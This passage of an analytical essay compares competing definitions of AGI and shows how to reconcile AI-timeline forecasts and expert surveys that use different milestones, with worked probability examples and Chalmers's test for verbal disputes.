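Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace a single AGI threshold with a scale, like the one used for self-driving cars. An *Emerging* AGI is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A *Competent* AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an *Expert* AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and an *Exceptional* AGI reaches the 99th. The top level is artificial superintelligence, which outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so they would compare an AI's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults.

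The scale makes definitions easier to compare. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI at the Emerging level, several older academic definitions at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Strong AGI would presumably be Exceptional or higher, with extra conditions on cost and speed.

A system needs to reach a level on only *most* cognitive tasks to qualify for it. Taken literally, this would make an AI that beat everyone at 51 per cent of tasks and was hopeless at the rest a superintelligence, but not strong AGI, which has to do "virtually everything" well.

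Scientific American also notes that Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to use, how many would make a system general, or how to measure the human baseline. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* offers a framework of cognitive abilities to supply the missing evidence. Another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead.

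Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel and was one of Morris's co-authors, now uses two thresholds. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that a *minimal AGI* can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. A *full AGI* covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so a headline that leaves out "minimal" could mislead readers by several years.

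A paper that Legg co-wrote in 2026 helps to show how well a minimal AGI must do these tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at median human level. This isn't quite the same as Competent AGI, though they say it is. The median adult can't program at all, so median human level at programming is close to zero, whereas a Competent AGI has to match the median *programmer*. The same gap exists for every skill that most people never learn.

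Legg has also proposed a test in which a system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings then spend months searching for a typical human task it can't do. Developers can't prepare for this search as they could for a fixed exam, but the result depends on how hard the teams search. Nobody could declare that a system had passed until months after it was built.

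Legg looks for a system's weakest point, while Demis Hassabis has proposed testing its highest achievement. In what Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test, a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This tests invention well because the answer can't be in the training data unless later writing has leaked in.

But the test doesn't fit well with Hassabis's definition of AGI, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed it, and a system that passed might still be unable to book a flight. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911, so the system might not have had enough to learn from.

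Even the breadth that Hassabis requires isn't clear. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that AGI should do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is more than "a broad range".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wanted to describe how much good such AI could do, and a vivid picture may suit that purpose better than an exact threshold.

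Of all these definitions, Amodei's is probably the closest to strong AGI. Its main weakness as a milestone is that the intelligence, the speed and the number of copies might not arrive together. If one copy needed a whole data centre to run, for example, we would have the intelligence he describes but not the number of copies.

### How long the task takes

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) also uses a scale instead of a single threshold, based on the length of tasks. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in images and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI has to carry out plans such as founding a startup. Ngo argues that a one-year AGI can do basically everything, because people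 can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo compares the AI with experts because most people have hardly any experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding means little.

The scale is useful for describing systems that fall short of AGI. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

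The main objection is that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. One commenter had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a laser sensor) would behave, and could then answer questions about it immediately. It was unclear whether answering them counted as a one-second task or a two-month task. Ngo replied that the fair comparison was with the whole period of research, which would require a one-month AGI, and that testing an AI on the specific questions that one expert had been studying would be unfair.

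The commenter also expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book long before it could do a month of original research, although both might take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. If that prediction is wrong, we can't infer much from *t* about what a system can do.

### Having skills or learning them

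Another commenter pointed out that some skills, such as surgery, take people more than a year to learn. An AI might be able to work in every existing profession but be unable to learn new ones. The commenter argued that people would still have a place in the economy in that case, because new professions would keep appearing.

Two hypothetical systems show how much this matters. The "veteran" can already do a thousand jobs but can't learn any more, while the "apprentice" can't do any yet but can learn any job in a week. If those thousand jobs make up most of the economy, the veteran meets OpenAI's definition and does well on Nilsson's employment test. The apprentice fails both until someone trains it, although Nilsson hoped for something like it, a general-purpose system that people could teach to do thousands of jobs. Strong AGI requires both the veteran's ability to do many jobs already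 and the apprentice's ability to learn new ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace the concept of AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which can learn to outperform people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They want to change the direction of research because they argue that, with limited resources, a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task.

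They also think that calling human intelligence "general" is a mistake. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. On this view, people think their intelligence is general because they don't notice what they can't do.

Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

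These claims about what brains can learn are compatible, because only one takes limits into account. The argument also makes little difference to most forecasts, since someone can predict AI that does everything people do without believing that people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues think the word still matters, because it can lead a field to pursue the wrong goal.

Learning speed is also hard to use as a milestone. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions like OpenAI's because the list of tasks to test would keep growing, but an average learning speed also depends on which tasks we include. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They don't set a time limit either, so an AI that took a century to master plumbing could still qualify. To forecast when AI will reach this milestone, someone would first have to choose the tasks and set a minimum learning speed.

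### Physical work, cost and speed

Early descriptions of human-level AI often included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and "grease a car." The later coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. "AGI" came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

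When a forecaster talks about "work" or "jobs", it therefore helps to ask whether that includes physical work. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, three years after publishing the charter.

Few definitions mention cost. Ngo deliberately left it out because he expected that once AI could do a task, it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. If he is wrong, a system could meet most of these definitions of AGI while costing a thousand times as much as the people it was supposed to replace.

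### The definitions compared

| Definition | Target | Compared with | Physical work | Learning new skills | Cost and speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs | An acceptable standard for each job | Included | Not required | Not stated | Exists |
| Charter definition | Economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
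| Competent AGI | Ability at most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Not required | Required | Not stated | Exists |
| *t*-AGI | Ability at most cognitive tasks | Most experts, given time *t* | Not required | Required for longer *t* | Limits only the humans' time | Exists |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Ability at typical cognitive tasks | Most people | Not required | Not stated | Not stated | Exists |
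| Legg's full AGI | Ability across all human cognition | People with exceptional achievements | Not required | Not stated | Not stated | Exists |
| Hassabis's AGI | Ability across human cognition | "Human-level", but Einstein in the test | Not required | Not stated | Not stated | Exists |
| Country of geniuses | Ability, speed and number of copies | Nobel Prize winners | Only through equipment a computer can control | Not stated | 10 to 100 times human speed, no price | Exists |
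| Transformative AI | Effect on society | Nobody | Only if the effect depends on it | Not required | Not stated | Has changed society |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Ability to learn | Humans at any task | Included | Required | Speed of learning only | Exists |
| Strong AGI | Ability at virtually everything | Top humans | Probably not required | Required | Faster and cheaper than people | Exists |

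### A forecast with no definition

The *State of AI Report*'s prediction from October 2026, "AGI 2027", doesn't answer any of the six questions. Its date does suggest that Nathan Benaich didn't mean Emerging AGI, because Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT had reached that level in 2023, and people don't usually predict things they think have already happened.

Benaich probably didn't mean transformative AI either, because that would require a change as large as the industrial revolution within about 14 months. But this inference assumes Benaich agrees with the reader about how fast society can change. If we always choose the definition that makes a forecast most plausible, we will rarely find that a forecaster was wrong.

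That leaves everything from Competent AGI to strong AGI. Suppose that in December 2027 a company has a system that beats the median professional at most computer work and can learn new skills. But it is still worse than the best people in most fields and costs more than the people it would replace. The prediction would be right if Benaich meant Competent AGI and wrong if he meant strong AGI. If he meant the charter's definition, whether it was right would depend on how we interpret "humans" and "most". We also can't tell whether 2027 is a deadline or the most likely year, or how confident he is.

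The best way to find out is to ask the forecaster. Asking which humans the AI is compared with would help more than asking whether physical work counts, because most of the remaining definitions don't require physical work. If the answer is "typical professionals", the forecaster may mean Competent AGI or one reading of the charter. If it is "the best in each field", the forecaster may mean strong AGI, Legg's full AGI or Amodei's country of geniuses. A question about cost would then help separate strong AGI from the other two.

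It may be even easier to describe the imagined system of December 2027 to Benaich and ask whether it would count as AGI, since many people can judge an example more easily than they can state a definition. If he couldn't be reached, his earlier statements would be the next best evidence, just as Legg's paper with Genewein helps explain Legg's forecast.

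## How to compare forecasts that use different definitions

We can often compare forecasts about different milestones by checking whether reaching one requires reaching the other. For example, AI can't match the best people at virtually every cognitive task without also matching typical people at nearly all of them, so the chance of the first by a given date can't be higher than the chance of the second by that date.

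In general, if milestone B can't happen before milestone A, then for every date *t*:

P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*)

This holds because in every possible future where B has happened by *t*, A has happened by then too. B's median therefore can't be earlier than A's.

The rule applies to one person's beliefs. Suppose Ann gives strong AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2030 but minimal AGI, Legg's term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, only 30 per cent. Ann has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing anything about AI. If it is Bob who gives minimal AGI 30 per cent, neither has made a mistake, but they disagree about the facts, because Ann would have to give minimal AGI at least 40 per cent to be consistent. If Bob had given it 60 per cent, they might agree about everything.

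The rule doesn't help if neither milestone requires the other. Narrow systems could transform the economy before strong AGI exists, and strong AGI could exist for a while before transforming it. A forecast of transformative AI therefore doesn't set an upper or lower bound on a forecast of strong AGI.

### Adding the time between two milestones

To turn a forecast for A into a forecast for B, we need the *lag*, which is the time between them. The lag is uncertain too, so it needs a probability for each possible length. For each year in which A might arrive, we multiply the chance of that year by the chance that the lag is short enough for B to arrive by *t*. Then we add up the results:

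P(B by *t*) = Σ P(A in year *s*) × P(lag ≤ *t* − *s*, given A in year *s*)

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks A will arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2032, and that B will follow either one year later (60 per cent) or ten years later (40 per cent). There are six possible outcomes:

| A arrives | Chance | B arrives if the lag is 1 year | B arrives if the lag is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 2028 (24%) | 2037 (16%) |
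| 2028 | 20% | 2029 (12%) | 2038 (8%) |
| 2032 | 40% | 2033 (24%) | 2042 (16%) |

Adding the median lag of one year to A's median of 2028 gives 2029 for B, which is four years too early. B arrives by 2029 only if A arrives by 2028 and the lag is one year, and the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The probability that B has arrived doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2033.

Averages do add up correctly. In this example, A's average date (2029.2) plus the average lag (4.6 years) equals B's average date (2033.8). But a forecaster who thinks A may never happen can't give an average date for it, which is a good reason to use medians. Medians also add up correctly if the length of the lag is certain.

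In the table, the lag doesn't depend on when A arrives. Suppose instead that the lag is one year if A arrives in 2027 or 2028, and ten years if A arrives in 2032. The forecast for A is the same, and the overall chances of a one-year and a ten-year lag are still 60 and 40 per cent, but B's median is now 2029. This kind of dependence is plausible for AI, because whatever makes one milestone arrive early, such as better methods or more computing power, would probably help with the next one too.

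Forecasters have used both the shortcut and the longer method. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Lifland added a year to get a median of 2031 for TED-AI. This adjustment was rough, but it may have been good enough for such an uncertain forecast.

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another AI Futures Project forecaster, used a method closer to the table. The project's model simulates many possible futures, each with its own dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI. As Lifland and colleagues explain, Halstead thought the model exaggerated the chance of a very long lag between the two because it ignored the possibility that AI would speed up the design and production of computer hardware. Halstead randomly capped the lag in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left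 it uncapped. To allow for unknown delays, Halstead also set a minimum lag of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

### The 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

The rule of order can also expose problems in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of the people contacted.

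One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour, which arrives when every occupation is automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were instructed to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

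Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047 for HLMI (1,714 people) and in 2116 for full automation (774 people).

These dates are in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so full automation shouldn't come after HLMI. The wording of the second question also refers to an occupation as a "task". Yet the pooled forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to random subsets of respondents, so the gap probably isn't due to more cautious people answering the second question.

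The 2016 and 2022 surveys both found the same pattern. In 2016, the median forecasts were 2061 for HLMI and 2136 for full automation, a gap of 75 years. In 2022, they were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, already noted that they expected full automation much later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something small. A machine might be better than any lawyer at drafting contracts, finding precedents and questioning witnesses, but be unable to run a case. On that reading, full automation is the harder milestone. But running a case is also a task, so someone who took "every task" literally would have to include it.

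The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for it. Anyone who had just answered 2100 for that occupation could hardly say 2050 for all of them. The people who were asked about HLMI didn't have to think about the hardest task. But "every task" includes the hardest one, so the people who had to consider the hardest case may have given the more careful answer, and this framing effect doesn't mean that the earlier date is better.

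A third difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought there was a large chance of disruption. Suppose they would give full automation an 80 per cent chance by 2116 without disruption. To lower that to 50 per cent, they would have to think there was a 37.5 per cent chance of a disruption that prevented it.

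In the survey by Grace and colleagues, changing the question format shifted forecasts for the same milestone, but by less than changing the definition did. Half the respondents gave the probability of each milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the year in which it would reach certain probabilities. For HLMI, the median was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second, a twofold difference. Asking about jobs instead of tasks roughly quadrupled the forecast wait, from 24 years to 93.

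Framing probably explains most of the gap between 2047 and 2116, because a gap in this direction is inconsistent with the literal meanings of the two questions. Respondents may well have been thinking of different events, but if so, the difference came from their own interpretation rather than the wording. It seems best to treat the two dates as answers to nearly the same question, and to conclude that the researchers' views on it were not very stable.

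Respondents were told to ignore adoption, so the 69 years should not be read as the time society needs to adopt HLMI once it exists. Sarma and colleagues come close to this reading in their RAND report when they write that full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. The gap also varies with the probability level. At 10 per cent it is only ten years, because the pooled forecast gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037.

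### A newer survey, and what its median leaves out

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The panel's definition, given earlier, allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. It also requires the system to be commercially available and to meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation.

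The experts' median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts first estimated the chance of this happening, and their median answer was 80 per cent. They then estimated when it would happen if it did, giving a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

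To get the overall chance by each date, we have to multiply these figures by 0.8. That gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, probably around 2057. (This is only approximate, because the middle answers to the two questions may have come from different people.)

The rule of order allows a comparison with the 2023 survey. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it is mostly harder to reach than LEAP's version of AGI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047, while the LEAP experts gave their easier milestone only about 40 per cent by 2050. Unless the LEAP experts expected a long wait for a commercial product, or for their colleagues to agree about it, they were more sceptical than the AI researchers surveyed about two and a half years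 earlier. This may be partly because the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

Both sets of dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. For example, METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected the best result by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

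### Different milestones called HLMI

Surveys use "HLMI" for several different milestones. In their influential 2012–2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a much easier milestone than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it. A machine that matched the typical worker in 60 per cent of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of Grace and colleagues'. Sarma and colleagues use both meanings in the same report.

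The two surveys also had different respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference about AGI and were also the most likely to reply. If Müller and Bostrom's dates differ from those of Grace and colleagues, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of respondents.

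*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used two definitions in one survey. The first described machines that could collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The paper called this *human-level* machine intelligence, which has the same initials as the *high-level* machine intelligence in the 2016 survey. The second was the 2016 "every task" wording, included so that the answers could be compared with those from 2016.

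The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reported a median forecast of 2030 from participants in its 2025 survey. This is not directly comparable with the forecast of 2047 from two years earlier, because the later definition leaves out physical work and the later respondents had chosen to enter a forecasting exercise run by people known for expecting rapid progress.

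Grace and colleagues' version implies all the others, so its median should be the latest for any one person. But the rule doesn't determine whether the project's version or the 90 per cent version should come first, because neither implies the other. An AI with no body could meet the project's version while robots still failed at a fifth of all tasks, and a system could meet the 90 per cent version while people were still better at some kinds of mathematics.

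### The same forecasters over time

Changes in belief are easier to see when the same people keep forecasting the same milestone. The AI Futures Project does this for a series of milestones. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's software engineers, a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace its researchers, and TED-AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as AI that is "much better than the best humans" at virtually all cognitive tasks.

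Superintelligence can't come before TED-AI, because AI that is much better than the best humans is also at least as good as they are. The earlier steps are almost as certain, because virtually all cognitive tasks should include AI research, and AI research includes a lot of programming.

Strong AGI is very close to the project's TED-AI milestone, though it isn't itself one of the project's milestones. It is a little harder to reach, because it must also be faster and cheaper than people. In the Asterisk essay of November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, and said their medians in April 2025 had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians match the project's records for TED-AI, as their November medians do. They either expected the extra requirements to add almost no delay or weren't distinguishing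 strong AGI from TED-AI.

The following medians come from the Asterisk essay, the project's records and its updates of April and August 2026:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
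| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April figures for TED-AI are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that these medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

The definition of TED-AI stayed the same, so these shifts reflect changes in belief. Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April 2026 they gave several reasons, including new results showing that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half months as they had previously estimated.

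One of their reasons could be mistaken for a change of definition. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed at 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year. An Automated Coder still meant an AI that a company would keep over its human engineers, but he now thought a less capable AI would meet that definition.

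In August the project added a method based on a different estimate of the same kind. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues show that this simple version gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier because he also considered the project's full model and other evidence.

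The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. He had also given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now every contributor to the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. Anyone at the top of that range had a median for TED-AI no later than 2027.

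We can learn something about the lag from these two forecasts together. If B can't happen before A, then P(B by *t*) divided by P(A by *t*) is the chance that B has happened by *t*, given that A has. Suppose one of the forecasters gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 70 per cent chance before 2028 and TED-AI 50 per cent. This implies a 71 per cent chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 if the Superhuman AI Researcher does, so in most cases the lag can be no more than a few months.

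In November 2025 Kokotajlo forecast strong AGI in 2030, and in August 2026 he forecast the Automated Coder in November 2027. It would be wrong to treat the second date as an update of the first, because they are for different milestones. According to the project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made a related mistake in early 2026, when they compared the group's old *most likely* year, 2027, with a *median* from its new model. They also presented the model's default forecast as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

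The project's older records are less consistent. Its graph of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts goes back to 2018, but the November 2020 entry is a 50 per cent chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, and the November 2023 entry is about automating 99 per cent of remote jobs. The change of milestone may explain part of the difference between those entries.

The conditions attached to a forecast can also change while the definition stays the same. Since August 2026, the project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite. If TED-AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 20 per cent chance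 of a slowdown that would delay it beyond that date, the overall chance is 40 per cent. Some of the change since November 2025 could be due to the new condition, but the jump between August and November 2026 can't be, because the conditions were essentially the same in both months.

### When similar numbers hide a disagreement

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg gave minimal AGI a better than even chance before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). The top of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI by the same deadline is also 65 per cent. A reader who saw only "AGI" and "65 per cent before 2028" would think that Legg and the project's most confident forecaster agreed.

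A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 almost certainly disagrees with Legg, who gives minimal AGI the same chance. TED-AI is much harder to reach than minimal AGI, so the forecaster must give minimal AGI at least 65 per cent. The forecaster could agree with Legg only if they were certain that TED-AI would also arrive before 2028 if minimal AGI did. They would far more likely put minimal AGI well above 65 per cent.

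The forecaster at the bottom of the range could agree with Legg about minimal AGI. Giving minimal AGI 65 per cent and TED-AI 35 per cent implies a 54 per cent chance that TED-AI arrives in time if minimal AGI does. But the two would probably still disagree about how soon TED-AI would follow. Legg has said that full AGI, which is roughly comparable to TED-AI, would come three to six years after minimal AGI. If he still thinks so, he should give full AGI almost no chance before 2028, because minimal AGI would have had to arrive by the end of 2024.

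The project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Legg may have allowed for one. If he thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay minimal AGI past the deadline, his 65 per cent would become 72 per cent under the project's assumption. The order of the two milestones also isn't quite certain. TED-AI has to do only *virtually* all cognitive tasks, while a system fails Legg's proposed test if a team can find one typical task that it can't do. A TED-AI with one strange weakness might therefore not count as a minimal AGI. Neither of these complications is likely to eliminate a gap of several years between Legg's and the project's expectations for expert-level AI.

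### A crowd that answers two questions at once

The same problem is harder to notice in a survey that asks for the date of "AGI" without defining it. Suppose ten forecasters have very similar beliefs about AI. Five take "AGI" to mean something easy to achieve, like minimal AGI, and answer 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The other five take it to mean something harder, like strong AGI, and answer 2038, 2040, 2040, 2042 and 2045.

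The median of all ten answers is 2034, halfway between 2030 and 2038. Nobody gave that date, and it isn't a forecast of either milestone. It can also move by several years when one person switches meanings. If someone who answered 2040 switches to the easy meaning and answers 2028, the median drops to between 2029 and 2030. If someone who answered 2028 switches to the hard meaning and answers 2040, it rises to 2039. A journalist could report either result as a dramatic change in expert opinion, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

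Averaging the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, makes the result more stable but no more meaningful. Suppose everyone gives the easy milestone a 90 per cent chance by 2034 and the hard one a 20 per cent chance. If half the group answers about each, the average is 55 per cent, which matches neither forecast. The spread of answers is misleading too, because ten people who largely agree appear to be divided into optimists and sceptics. Asking all ten about both milestones would fix this by giving separate medians, about 2028 for the easy one and 2040 for the hard one. The 12 years between them would be the group's estimate of how much longer the hard one will take.

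## How to find out whether two forecasters disagree about the facts

Two people arguing about AGI can find out whether they disagree about more than the word by agreeing not to use it. When OpenAI released its model o3 in spring 2025, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Other people thought the improvements were marginal at best, according to AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. Without saying "AGI", Cowen and one of these sceptics could ask each other whether o3 could book a holiday without help, or whether a bank would be using it in place of junior analysts a year later. If they gave different answers to any such question, they would disagree about something they could check. Otherwise, they would disagree only about what to call o3.

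The procedure has four steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, such as "human-level AI".
2. Have each person say what they expect to observe, and by when.
3. Look for a statement that one person accepts and the other rejects.
4. Check that the statement matters, by asking whether the two would agree about the original question if they came to agree about this one.

If they find a statement like this, they can argue about it instead. If they look hard and find none, the dispute was probably about what the word means.

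### Chalmers on verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers described the test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) and called it the method of elimination. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he does. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so once they distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

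Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises *wholly* because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in the sentence. If they also disagree about the facts, the dispute is only partly verbal. Most arguments about AGI probably involve both kinds of disagreement.

People can differ over whether AGI has arrived because they mean different things by the word or because they disagree about the facts. Agüera y Arcas and Bach differ mostly because they use the word differently. But two people who both mean strong AGI could still disagree if one of them believed a rumour about a secret system.

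The method has an advantage over asking people for definitions, because many people can't give one. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus may both be unable to define "fish" exactly, but we can still see that they agree on these facts about whales.

If both people have definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own label. Suppose one person defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work, and the other defines it as AI that can learn any job as quickly as a person. We can then call these AGI₁ and AGI₂, and ask both people when each will arrive and how it will affect wages.

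The same method can reveal disagreement between people who think they agree. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site about clear reasoning, suggests asking people what they expect to see without letting them say "Artificial Intelligence", "computers" or "think". It predicts their expectations may conflict quite a lot.

Sometimes the method fails because there are no other words for what someone means. If a language's only moral word was "good", people who banned it couldn't express a moral disagreement, but they might still have one. Chalmers thinks this is rare and happens only with very basic concepts. Consciousness might be one of them. Someone who thinks that AGI has to be conscious may expect the same observations as everyone else and still disagree with them about something real. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't have this problem, because they can be stated in plenty of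 other words.

### Why people may never agree on a meaning

If everyone adopted one definition of AGI, much of this would be unnecessary. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people won't agree on one definition for some words. He imagined a bowling game with no points or referees, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy and another for spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions, know that other people use different standards, and try to convert them.

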